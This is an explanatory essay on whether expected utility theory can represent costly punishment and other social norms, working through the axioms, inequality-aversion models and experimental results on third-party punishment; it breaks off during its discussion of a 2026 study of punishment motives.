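# Can human cultural norms such as costly punishment be represented in expected-utility terms?

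## What does it mean to represent a norm by expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under risk in economics and philosophy. Each possible outcome has a number called its utility, and a person prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Social norms are shared rules about what is appropriate, which people follow partly because others follow them and expect them to do the same. People often make sacrifices to uphold these rules, and researchers disagree about how much of that behaviour the theory can represent.

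Suppose one person, the divider, receives 100 points, worth real money, and may pass any share of them to a recipient who has none. He passes nothing. A bystander who has watched this has 50 points of her own and may give up any number of them. For every point she gives up, the divider loses three. She will never deal with either of them again, and neither will learn who she is. She gives up 10 points, which leaves the divider with 70.

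This looks like a mistake if we consider only her material payoff, meaning the money or goods she receives, because she goes home with 40 points when she could have had 50. A utility function that fits her choice must assign a higher number to the result with the fine than to the result without it. That is easy to arrange, but the same function must also fit everything else she would choose, including her choices when the results depend on chance, and this is harder.

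### Norms and punishment

A utility function represents one person's preferences, so it cannot represent a norm itself, which belongs to a group. At best it represents the preferences of someone who follows the norm or makes others follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its various members, kept in place by social pressure. They cover theft and broken promises, but also how close to stand to someone in conversation. Their content varies between cultures, though every culture seems to have some. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (Anderson 2000) adds that members regard the standard as binding on them, even where nobody thinks of it as a moral matter, as with fashion.

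People enforce norms by gossip, criticism and exclusion, and sometimes by costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own material payoff to reduce that of someone who broke a norm. Punishment by the victim is called second-party punishment. Anderson describes experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people playing firms paid to punish workers who shirked, with no prospect of dealing with those workers again. Punishment by a bystander whom the violation did not harm is called third-party punishment. It is better evidence that the punisher is enforcing a rule, because a victim who hits back may be reacting only to the injury. Many violations, such as not voting, also have no particular victim, so if bystanders don't punish them, probably nobody will.

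### The four axioms

Expected utility theory starts from preferences, and the numbers come later. The objects of preference are lotteries, which are options with known probabilities of various outcomes. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery too, with a probability of one. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what pattern a person's preferences over lotteries must have if expected utility is to reproduce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions, which in words are these:

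- Completeness: of any two lotteries A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both, in which case she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B for sure and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.
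- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then she finds a lottery with B at probability p and C at probability 1 − p at least as good as the same lottery with A in B's place, whatever C and p are.

The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument, which the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* sets out. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and now holds z. She will pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z. She then holds z again, but has paid three fees.

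Completeness is more doubtful. It holds trivially if a preference is whatever a person picks, because she always picks something, but if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, she may not have one. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses Sartre's example of a young man who must either care for his sick mother or join the French Resistance. He may think long and hard and still neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. Many theorists therefore ask only that a person's preferences could be completed without breaking the other axioms. Several different utility functions may then fit her preferences equally well.

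Continuity requires that, however good or bad an outcome is, a small enough probability of it can be outweighed, which is hard to reconcile with absolute prohibitions. Independence requires a person to compare two lotteries only where they differ. Norms about giving people fair chances can conflict with this seemingly plausible requirement.

### From a gamble to a number

The axioms matter because they make utility measurable. The method, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and von Neumann and Morgenstern later used, is to find the gamble that a person regards as exactly as good as a sure thing. Suppose the bystander ranks three outcomes in the order shown, best first.

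| Outcome | Divider's points | Recipient's points | Bystander's points | Utility | Utility on another scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 60 |
| Fine | 70 | 0 | 40 | 0.6 | 40 |
| No fine | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose we offer her a choice between the fine for sure and a gamble that yields the fair split with probability p and "no fine" otherwise. In the original situation the divider decides the split, but she can still have preferences about outcomes she doesn't control. She takes the gamble when p is 0.9 and the fine when p is 0.2. By continuity, she is indifferent at some p in between, say 0.6. If we set the utility of "no fine" at 0 and that of the fair split at 1, the utility of the fine must equal the expected utility of the gamble, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

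We can use this number to work out how she should choose between options she has not yet been offered. Suppose the first option is an even chance of the fine or no fine, and the second is a 25 per cent chance of the fair split and otherwise no fine. Their expected utilities are 0.3 and 0.25, so she should take the first. This follows from independence. Because she is indifferent between the fine and a 60 per cent chance of the fair split, she should not mind if that gamble replaces the fine in the first option. The first option then gives her a 30 per cent chance of the fair split (half of 60), which is better than 25 per cent. If she still picks the second option, no utility function over these three outcomes fits her preferences.

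The general proof works the same way. For every outcome between the best and the worst, we find the gamble between those two that the person thinks equally good. Independence lets us replace each prize in any lottery with its matching gamble. Assuming she doesn't care how many stages a lottery has, we can then multiply out the probabilities to reduce every lottery to a single number, the overall chance of the best outcome. That number is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers the lottery in which it is higher. Conversely, anyone whose preferences follow an expected utility function satisfies all four axioms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves both the existence and the uniqueness of the function in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step.

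A person's utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. If u fits the person's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b. The last column of the table, 50u + 10, fits the bystander's preferences as well as the column before it. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in their zero and the size of a degree. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes. The step from no fine to fine is one and a half times the step from fine to fair split, whether computed as 0.6 against 0.4 or as 30 against 20. Ratios of the utilities themselves do change, so it would be meaningless to call the fine "four times as good" as no fine because 40 is four times 10.

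### What an outcome may contain

None of the axioms restricts what an outcome can include or what a person may care about in it. Selfishness is the further assumption that utility depends only on one's own material payoff and rises with it. Under that assumption, the bystander prefers 50 points to 40 and never pays to punish. If she does pay, her choice contradicts the selfishness assumption but not the axioms. A single preference between two sure outcomes cannot violate any of the axioms, because one can always assign the preferred outcome a higher number. A violation requires several inconsistent choices, such as a cycle or the wrong answer to the question about 30 and 25 per cent.

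Economists have sometimes confused this point. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* cites Amartya Sen, who sometimes wrote as though preferring something meant thinking oneself better off with it. The chapter's counterexamples include parents who choose shoes for a seven-year-old with the child's good in mind, and drivers who shoot other drivers in a rage and are plainly not pursuing their own advantage. Thoma traces part of the confusion to an older meaning of "utility". If utility were pleasure, and rationality meant maximising one's own, it could never be rational to make someone else happy if doing so reduced one's own pleasure.

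Anderson distinguishes the expected-utility hypothesis from the self-interest hypothesis and criticizes both as descriptions of people. Her evidence against expected utility is that people misjudge probabilities, care about sunk costs and rank options inconsistently. She calls the hypothesis "so thoroughly discredited on empirical grounds" that its survival as a working assumption has few parallels. She cites other evidence against self-interest, such as the firms that paid to punish shirkers. A perfectly selfish person could make all the errors she cites against expected utility, and someone who punishes on principle might make none of them.

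An outcome can also include facts about how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that if an act involves a lie, the lie may be counted as a feature of every outcome of that act. Likewise, "the divider kept 100 points" and "the divider kept 100 points and broke a rule" can be different outcomes with different utilities. If there is no limit on which facts an outcome can include, the theory could fit any behavior.

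### Representation and motive

A representation, in the sense of the theorem, is a utility function whose expected value ranks options exactly as the person's preferences do. It need not describe anything in her mind. The bystander's 0.6 is compatible with anger at the divider, a wish to teach him a lesson, a dislike of unequal results or a sense of duty. The number only represents her preference for the fine, so the fine's higher utility was not her reason for punishing.

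Economists count obligations among the things that shape a person's preferences, whereas ordinary speech often contrasts the two. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Bonnie, who stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. Ordinarily one might say that she would have preferred to go out with her friends, but an economist would say that she preferred to stay at home because of her promise. A person who obeys a norm reluctantly and a person who enjoys obeying it can therefore have the same utility function.

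Philosophers disagree about whether utilities measure anything real. Thoma calls those who treat utility as the strength of a person's desires realists, and those who treat it as a convenient summary of her preferences constructivists. If someone breaks the axioms, constructivists hold that she has no utility function, while realists hold that she still has desires of various strengths but has failed to act on them as she should. The representation theorem alone cannot show that the realists are right, because preferences that fit an expected utility function may also fit other kinds of formula, and something else must determine which one matches the person's actual desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) go further in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, arguing that such theorems can neither establish what a person's utilities are nor justify the rule that she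 should maximise them.

### Fitting, predicting and justifying

A utility function can fit the bystander's choices if and only if those choices, taken together, satisfy the axioms. Finding a simple function that predicts what she and other people will do in a new situation is harder. One could fit her past choices by listing them and giving the chosen option the higher number each time, but the list would not predict her next choice. Prediction requires an assumption about what people care about, stated in advance and with few adjustable numbers.

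Whether she is right to punish is a third question, which we can't answer by showing that her choices satisfy the axioms or that a model predicts them. A consistently cruel person satisfies the axioms as well as a consistently kind one, and a model may predict both perfectly. Nor would violations of the axioms answer it. If experiments show that people break the axioms when they enforce norms, the people may be choosing irrationally, or the axioms may require more than rationality does.

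Questions of justification bring in utilitarianism, which has little in common with expected utility theory beyond the word "utility". The founders of utilitarianism, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, used the word to mean pleasure and the absence of pain, and they judged acts by the total across everyone affected. Expected utility theory concerns one person's choices. Its utility is what the forum post *VNM expected utility theory* calls "decision utility". It describes what she would choose, and people sometimes choose things that leave them worse off. The two theories can be combined, and many moral philosophers hold that one ought to maximise expected moral goodness. But a person can accept the axioms of expected utility theory without caring about anyone else, and someone who cares a great deal about others can still reject adding up their welfare.

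The theorem does not supply utilities that can be added across people. Suppose a second onlooker finds fines distasteful, and assigns 0 to the fine, 0.5 to no fine and 1 to the fair split. Added to the bystander's utilities, this gives the fine a total of 0.6 and no fine a total of 0.5, so the fine wins. Doubling the second onlooker's numbers changes nothing about that person's preferences, but the fine still totals 0.6 while no fine now totals 1, so no fine wins. Two people may also rank every lottery the same way although one finds the possibilities anything from hellish to wonderful and the other finds them all rather bad. Adding utilities across people therefore requires some further basis for comparing them, and a view about whose wishes to include. The bystander's wish to see the divider fined is in her own utility function because she acts on it, but it does not automatically belong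 in a moral total.

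## Which utility functions predict that a bystander will pay to punish?

The divider and the bystander in the example above come from an experiment. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) put 66 students in Zurich into groups of three, with the same 100, 0 and 50 points and the same three-for-one fines. The divider, whom economists call the dictator, could give the recipient 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points. Each point was worth 0.3 Swiss francs. The instructions used only the neutral phrase "deduction points" for the fines.

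Each bystander stated how much she would spend on punishment at each possible transfer before she learned what the dictator had given. About 60 per cent of the 22 bystanders punished at each transfer below 50. On average, all 22 spent 14 points punishing a dictator who gave nothing, which cost him 42, and about 2.8 points less for every 10 points he gave. An equal split drew almost no punishment. A dictator who gave nothing still came out slightly ahead, with 58 points on average instead of 50.

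Fehr and Fischbacher also tested whether bystanders enforce cooperation. Two players each had 10 points and could either keep them or give them all to the other player. The experimenter tripled any points given. A player earns more by keeping the points, whatever the other does, but each ends up with 30 if both give and only 10 if both keep. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and keeping the points is called defecting. Each player then received another 15 points. A bystander received 40 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing each player, with each point spent again removing three from that player. The results for the 24 bystanders were as follows.

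| Player punished | Other player | Points before punishment (punished player, other player, bystander) | Bystanders who punished | Average points spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperator | 55, 15, 40 | 11 | 3.4 |
| Defector | Defector | 25, 25, 40 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 15, 55, 40 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 45, 45, 40 | 1 | 0.1 |

Bystanders mostly punished people who defected on a cooperator. A utility function that explains punishment should predict both this pattern and the one in the dictator game.

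### Functions that predict no punishment

Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude in their research review, *Social Preferences*, that a large majority of people care in some way about other people's payoffs. But this alone does not explain punishment. Someone who spends one point to remove three from the dictator must place a negative value on the dictator's money, and several well-known utility functions rule that out.

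The simplest utility function is pure altruism, in which utility is the bystander's own payoff plus some positive number w times everyone else's total payoff. Each point she spends on punishment changes her utility by −1 − 3w, so the more altruistic she is, the less she wants to punish.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a more refined function in 2002, in which people care about the worst-off person and about the total. Fehr and Charness give a formula that amounts to this:

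U = (1 − g) × own payoff + g × [d × lowest payoff + (1 − d) × total payoff]

Here g is the weight on other people's welfare, and d is the share of that weight given to the worst-off person. Punishing a dictator who gave nothing lowers the bystander's payoff by one and the total payoff by four, and leaves the recipient at zero. No term in the formula increases, so it predicts that she won't punish. She might punish if the fine went to the recipient, but in this experiment the money disappears.

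In Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's 2000 model, people care about their own payoff and about how close their share of the total is to an equal one. The bystander starts with 50 of 150 points, exactly a third. If she spends 10 on punishment, she holds 40 of 110, or 36 per cent, so she has paid to move away from her ideal share. Fehr and Fischbacher show that this result does not depend on her starting with exactly a third. With 30 of 130 points, her share would be too small, but spending one point would reduce it further, to 29 of 126. The model also implies that she should not care whether she fines the dictator or the recipient, if he has any money, because either fine would change her share by the same amount.

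Models in which people repay unkind intentions towards themselves also predict no punishment here, because the dictator has done nothing to the bystander.

### Inequality aversion

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike having less than others and, usually more weakly, having more. For a group of n people, person i's utility is

U = xᵢ − [a/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [b/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

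where x stands for material payoffs and the sums run over all the other people. The number a measures the dislike of being behind and b the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that a is at least as large as b, and that b lies between 0 and 1. Someone with b above 1 would burn her own money just to reduce her lead.

Suppose the dictator gives nothing and the bystander spends p points. He then has 100 − 3p, she has 50 − p and the recipient has 0. As long as p is below 25, the dictator is ahead of her by 50 − 2p and she is ahead of the recipient by 50 − p, so her utility is

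U = (50 − p) − (a/2)(50 − 2p) − (b/2)(50 − p)

Each point she spends brings her two points closer to the dictator, which is worth a to her, and one point closer to the recipient, which is worth b/2. She therefore punishes only if a + b/2 is greater than 1, the value of the point she gives up. If it is, she spends 25 points, which leaves her and the dictator with 25 each. Spending more would put her ahead of him and lower her utility.

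For any transfer below 50, the same rule has her spend either half of the amount by which the transfer falls short of 50 or nothing. The bystander who gave up 10 points when the dictator kept everything fits this function only if her a + b/2 happens to be exactly 1, which makes her indifferent between all amounts from 0 to 25. Her choice is still consistent with the axioms. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) describes a later version with squared terms. Charles Bellemare and colleagues introduced it because people often choose intermediate amounts where the original function implies extreme ones.

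A function with only two adjustable numbers can be tested on data that played no part in choosing them. Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of a and b to match behaviour in earlier ultimatum games. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes a division of a sum of money, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. As Nunnari and Pozzi report the distribution, a is 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 for 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent of people, and b is 0, 0.25 and 0.6 for 30, 30 and 40 per cent. Since a may not be smaller than b, there is only one way to match them up:

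| Share of people | a | b | a + b/2 | Punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | No |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4.3 | Yes |

So 40 per cent of bystanders should punish, and average spending per bystander should be 40 per cent of what each punisher spends. The last column of the next table comes from the straight line Fehr and Fischbacher fitted to their data.

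| Points given | Predicted spending by a punisher | Predicted average over all bystanders | Average in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| 20 | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction that 40 per cent would punish is too low, but among 22 people the gap between 40 and 60 per cent is only about four individuals. The predicted amount fits better. If 60 per cent punished a dictator who gave nothing, and the overall average was 14 points, each punisher spent about 23 points, against a prediction of 25.

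The function also predicts behaviour well in part of the prisoner's dilemma. When one player defects on a cooperator, the defector is 15 points ahead of the bystander, and the same condition on a and b applies. The function predicts that a bystander who punishes will spend 7.5 points, which makes their payoffs equal. Eleven bystanders (46 per cent) punished, and they spent 7.3 points on average.

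### Generosity and punishment from one function

Fehr and Schmidt did not design their function for bystanders. Fehr and Charness explain that it answered an older puzzle, which was that the same people sometimes pay to help others and sometimes pay to harm them. Altruism cannot explain the harm and spite cannot explain the help. With two people, the function reduces to

- U = (1 + a) × own payoff − a × the other's payoff, for someone who is behind;
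- U = (1 − b) × own payoff + b × the other's payoff, for someone who is ahead.

With their own money held fixed, someone who is behind thus prefers the other person to have less, and someone who is ahead prefers them to have more. A dictator starts out ahead, and shares equally if b is greater than 0.5. The responder in an ultimatum game is behind if the offer is low, and rejects any share smaller than a/(1 + 2a). This threshold is a quarter of the money if a is 0.5, and a third if a is 1.

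The function can also explain why people who care about fairness act selfishly in some markets. In an example from Fehr and Charness, a proposer offers two responders 3 per cent of the money, and if both accept, a random draw determines which of them gets it. If each responder expects the other to accept, she expects that refusing will leave her with nothing and the proposer with 97 per cent. Accepting gives her an even chance of getting the 3 per cent and otherwise leaves her where refusing would have. Accepting therefore has the higher expected utility, however much she dislikes being behind, because she can't prevent the inequality. This means we can't infer from selfish behaviour in a competitive market that people have selfish preferences.

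### How strong is the dislike of inequality?

Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 later estimates of a and b from 40 articles, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and obtained means of 0.467 for a and 0.331 for b. Fehr and Charness report means of 0.533 and 0.326 from a slightly larger version of the dataset. With Fehr and Charness's means, a + b/2 is about 0.70, so a person with average preferences would not punish the dictator. She would punish only if each point she spent removed more than about 4.1 points from him, instead of three. Adding two standard errors to both means still leaves a + b/2 just under 1.

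This does not contradict the experiment, because the average person's choice is a poor guide to how many people punish. In the 1999 distribution, the means of 0.85 and 0.315 put the average person barely above the threshold, yet 60 per cent of people are below it. Likewise, a population whose average is 0.70 may include many punishers.

The estimates also vary with the method. Nunnari and Pozzi cite a study by Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann that measured a and b for each person and found averages of 1.18 and 0.47, well above the threshold. Fehr and Charness report a mean a of only 0.266 from dictator experiments, where the other person is passive, but 0.727 from games in which both people make decisions. The larger figure may partly reflect resentment, because there is no obvious reason for a dislike of having less to be almost three times as strong when the other person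 also makes decisions.

Fehr and Charness also compare how common each type of preference is. The studies in the next table asked people to choose repeatedly between an equal division of money and various unequal ones, some with the chooser ahead and some behind. In both positions, altruists put a positive or zero value on the other person's money, and envious people put a negative or zero value on it.

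| Type | Five student samples | Four general population samples |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |

Two of the four general-population samples come from the same German panel, surveyed in different years. The Danish sample has about twice as many altruists as inequality-averse people, while the German one has about five times as many inequality-averse people as altruists. Three further studies, one in Denmark and two in Switzerland, used an algorithm to sort people into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. Each study found three groups, with 37 to 51 per cent of people inequality averse, 30 to 34 per cent altruistic and 15 to 33 per cent mainly selfish.

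### Is inequality the motive?

The figures for students raise a problem for the Fehr–Schmidt explanation of the Zurich results. Since b is below 1, only people with an a above 0.5 can reach the threshold for punishment, so every punisher must dislike being behind. The inequality-averse and the envious together make up only 11 to 22 per cent of the five student samples, yet about 60 per cent of the student bystanders in Zurich punished. The samples come from different universities, and a fairly small survey can misjudge the proportions, but the gap is wide. One difference is that the people in those tests had nobody to blame for the inequality, whereas the Zurich bystanders were responding to a dictator who could have shared and did not.

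Other experiments also suggest that people seldom pay to reduce inequality for its own sake. Charness and Rabin let students, who would receive 400 either way, choose whether another person got 400 or 750, and 69 per cent chose 750. Half were even willing to give up 25 to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel then asked about 380 economics and business students to divide money among three people, with the chooser's own payoff fixed. Fehr and Charness report that these students cared about the total payoff and about the worst-off person, and that reducing inequality as such had no significant effect on their choices.

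Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt replied in 2006 that the choice of participants had produced this result. Most students of economics and business preferred the larger total, but most people in other groups, including students of other subjects and junior bank employees, preferred equality. This fits the difference between students and the general population and is a good reason not to dismiss inequality aversion in general. It is less useful for explaining what the bystanders in Zurich did, since a taste that is rare among students cannot easily account for why most of them punished.

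Some evidence also supports inequality aversion. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) examined dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games in 15 societies, from American undergraduates to hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, the Arctic and Africa. It tested whether differences in inequality aversion alone, expressed as a single number, could explain why behaviour varied so much, and the data supported most of its predictions.

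Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, simulated the evolution of players in groups of four who could contribute to a common project and punish each other. Players adjusted their readiness to punish whenever they had contributed at least as much as the others but earned no more. Over many generations, punishment rose to the level that Fehr and Gächter had observed in experiments. The simulation shows that a dislike of being behind could have produced such behaviour. But the punishers were also victims, and they were programmed from the start to punish in proportion to the other player's shortfall.

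### Testing the models against each other

Fehr and Fischbacher compared inequality aversion with two models in which the offender's conduct matters. In David Levine's model, people are willing to pay to harm those they believe are selfish or spiteful. In a model by Armin Falk and Fischbacher, people punish inequality because they consider it unfair, rather than to restore equality. All three predict that bystanders will punish a stingy dictator, but they make different predictions for another experiment, in which Fehr and Fischbacher compared punishment by victims and by bystanders among 92 students. Each recipient could punish either the dictator who had decided her own payoff or one from a different group.

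Recipients punished their own dictator about twice as hard as the other dictator, spending 4.5 points rather than 2.1 for every 10 points by which the transfer fell short of an equal split. Inequality aversion predicts such a difference, because each point a recipient's own dictator keeps widens the gap between the two of them by two points, while each point the other dictator keeps widens the gap between that dictator and the recipient by only one. Levine's model predicts no difference, since a stingy transfer reveals the same character whoever receives it.

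However, inequality aversion also implies that a recipient who got a generous transfer from her own dictator should punish the other dictator less, since she is not as far behind him. The size of her own transfer had no significant effect on how much she punished. Levine's model correctly predicts this, but Falk and Fischbacher's does not. None of the three models fits all the results.

A more direct test is to give the bystander as much money as the dictator. The Fehr–Schmidt function compares the bystander's payoff only with each of the others' payoffs, and has no term for the gap between the dictator and the recipient. Every point she spends on punishing the dictator would put her further ahead of him, so the function predicts that she will never punish, however badly he has treated the recipient.

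Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2025) ran this test online in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*. A dictator with 50 cents gave either half or nothing, and a bystander with either 25 or 50 cents could spend up to 10 to punish him. When the dictator gave nothing, bystanders with 25 cents spent 2.3 cents on average and those with 50 spent between 1.6 and 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bystanders with less money reported more envy, but those who punished more were angrier, not more envious. In a second experiment, the dictator had 100 cents. When he gave nothing, bystanders who also had 100 spent 3.7 cents on punishment, and those with 50 spent 2.7. The stakes were tiny, and envy may still play a small part. But the formula implies that bystanders with as much money as the dictator should have spent nothing, and they spent about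 as much as the others.

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, doubt that bystanders punish much. They point out that in the usual experiment punishing is the only thing a bystander can do, so anyone who acts by mistake or to please the experimenter is counted as punishing. People who state in advance what they would do may also overestimate their anger. In their own experiment, 65 students watched someone take four of another person's five dollars. In the next round they could give the taker money, leave him alone or destroy some of his money, at a cost of one dollar for every four. Only 11 paid to punish him, and punishment by the witnesses as a group was not statistically significant, whereas punishment by victims was. The witnesses reported envy but hardly any anger.

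Deciding in advance probably does not explain the difference, because Jordan and colleagues also varied this and found no effect on punishment. The option to reward or do nothing may explain more of it, and so may having the students punish in a separate round with new money. Either way, the result gives little support to inequality aversion, since these witnesses envied the offender but mostly did not punish him.

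An outcome-based utility function, which depends only on who ends up with which material payoff, can predict punishment if it includes a dislike of inequality between other people. Suppose the bystander's utility is her own payoff minus c times the gap between the dictator's and the recipient's payoffs. Each point she spends on punishment closes that gap by three points, so she punishes if c is greater than a third, however much money she has herself. Jordan and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with such a motive.

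This addition does not explain why five of the 24 bystanders in the prisoner's dilemma punished players who had both defected. Those players had 25 points each, so there was no gap between them to close, and the bystander had more than either of them, with 40. When both players cooperated, they had 45 each, more than the bystander, and only one bystander punished them. The Fehr–Schmidt function predicts the opposite pattern, in which nobody punishes the defectors and anyone whose a is above 2 pays to bring the cooperators down to her level. *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment* derives a similar prediction, that inequality-averse people will under some conditions punish cooperators in games where a group contributes to a common fund. Only five people punished the defectors, and they spent little, but they punished the poorer pair and spared the richer one, which is easier to explain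 if they were responding to what the players had done than to how much money the players had.

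## Do people punish for what punishment achieves?

The bystander who fines the divider may hope to change how he treats people in future, which is deterrence. Or she may simply want him to lose money because of what he did, which is retribution. A utility function can represent either motive, or a mixture. Suppose that taking one point from the divider costs her c points. She pays if

q × D + R > c

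where q is the probability that taking the point prevents a later violation, D is what preventing it is worth to her, and R is what his loss is worth to her in itself.

If she cares only about deterrence, R is zero and she should never punish in secret, because a man who does not know about a punishment cannot learn from it. She should also stop once he has no further chance to offend, or once she sees that fines don't change anyone's behaviour. If she cares only about retribution, D is zero and none of this should matter to her. Under both motives she has less reason to punish as c rises, so her response to c does not show which one she has. It can show whether she is instead following a rule that offenders must suffer however high c is.

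### Punishment in secret

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested whether people would pay for retribution alone. Each game had three anonymous players: a punisher, a partner and a trustee. The punisher and the partner could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to the trustee, which the experimenters multiplied by a whole number from 2 to 6. The trustee then sent back nothing, a quarter or half of one player's multiplied money, while a computer decided what the other player got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it on punishment. Every 10 centimes the punisher spent cost the trustee 20.

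The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 of these games, with different people every time. In some games the trustee decided what to return to the punisher, and in others what to return to the partner. In a control version the computer made both decisions. Punishment was either open, in which case the trustee learned of it from a letter, or hidden. Trustees did not know how much money they had received in total or how much the computer had sent back, so they could not infer from a low final payment that someone had punished them. The punishers had to pass a quiz to show they understood this.

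The design separates three motives. The table shows, for each one, whether someone with only that motive would punish a trustee more after an unfair transfer than after a fair one.

| Motive | Open punishment | Hidden punishment | Computer chose the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inequality aversion or spite | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People did punish in secret, and they punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning a quarter or a half. This held both when the punisher was the victim and when only the partner was the victim, although the result for the amount spent fell just short of statistical significance when only the partner was the victim. Hidden punishment was also heavier when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had made that choice, so a dislike of unequal payoffs cannot fully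 explain it.

They punished more often, and spent more, when the trustee would find out. Whether a transfer was fair affected the decision to punish half to two-thirds as much in secret as in the open. The extra spending in the open suggests that people also value deterrence, but Crockett and colleagues point out that part of it may be retribution too, since a punisher may want the trustee to know because the knowledge hurts. The experiment therefore shows that R is above zero for many people, but it does not measure D cleanly.

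Victims spent more than unharmed punishers on hidden punishment of deliberate unfairness, but both groups spent about the same extra amount when punishment was open. Being harmed therefore seems to increase the wish for retribution but not the wish to send a message. The unharmed punishers were not quite bystanders, because they had entrusted money to the same trustee, and they may have felt some sympathy for a partner in the same position.

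### What punishers say about their motives

After the games, Crockett and colleagues asked the punishers why they had punished. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrent reasons at 3.06 on average and retributive reasons at only 1.75. Those who rated deterrence higher tended to spend more on open punishment relative to secret punishment (a correlation of 0.42). But retributive ratings were almost unrelated to how much more people spent in secret to punish deliberate unfairness than to punish unfairness caused by a computer (a correlation of 0.02). People may not have known that they were retributive, or they may not have wanted to admit it. Either way, a utility function based on their stated reasons would have been misleading.

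Nine years earlier, Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, had proposed testing whether people would punish someone who would never find out about it. He was discussing a brain-scanning study by Dominique de Quervain, Fehr and others, in which people could punish a partner who had abused their trust. Among the eleven who imposed the maximum punishment when it was free, those with more activity in brain regions associated with reward also punished more when they had to pay. Elster concluded that people punish because they expect it to feel good. Crockett and colleagues are more cautious, because the same regions respond to the prospect of distant rewards, so the activity might reflect the expected benefits of deterrence. Activity in these regions also doesn't always indicate pleasure.

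Judgements about hypothetical crimes also suggest that people punish for retribution. Crockett and colleagues cite work by Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson in which the penalties people chose depended more on the severity of the crime than on the likelihood of further offences. Someone who valued punishment only for its effects would care a lot about that likelihood. But the participants paid nothing for the penalties they chose, so we can't tell from their answers how much retribution is worth to them.

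In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) looked for such motives in 2,010 people from representative samples of the British and American populations. In five games, the participant had 70 pence and another player had 10, 30 or 50. The other player either stole 20 pence from the participant or did nothing, and in one of the games a computer made this choice. The participant could then pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of the other player's money (only 10 pence in one version). In a sixth game, the participant had a pound and could punish a player who stole from someone else. Claessens and colleagues compared each person's twelve decisions with nine patterns. The table shows the most informative ones.

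| Pattern | Whom the participant punishes | People who fit it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 873 (43%) |
| Egalitarian | Thieves, where this makes payoffs more equal | 136 (7%) |
| Avoid being behind | A thief who has ended up richer than the participant | 129 (6%) |
| Norm-enforcing | Everyone who steals on purpose | 24 (1%) |
| Deterrent | Everyone who steals from the participant on purpose | 15 (1%) |
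| None of the nine | | 816 (41%) |

These figures appear to support inequality aversion as a motive, but the two patterns sensitive to inequality require only one or two punishments in twelve decisions, while the deterrent and norm-enforcing patterns require four and five. Someone who is occasionally angry enough to pay to punish will therefore fit the first two more easily. Claessens and colleagues reply that a pattern's cost poorly predicted how common it was, since punishing everyone every time was fairly common. Another common pattern was to punish only the player who stole from a third person. That theft also created the largest gap between two players, so it is unclear whether people were reacting to the gap or to the theft itself.

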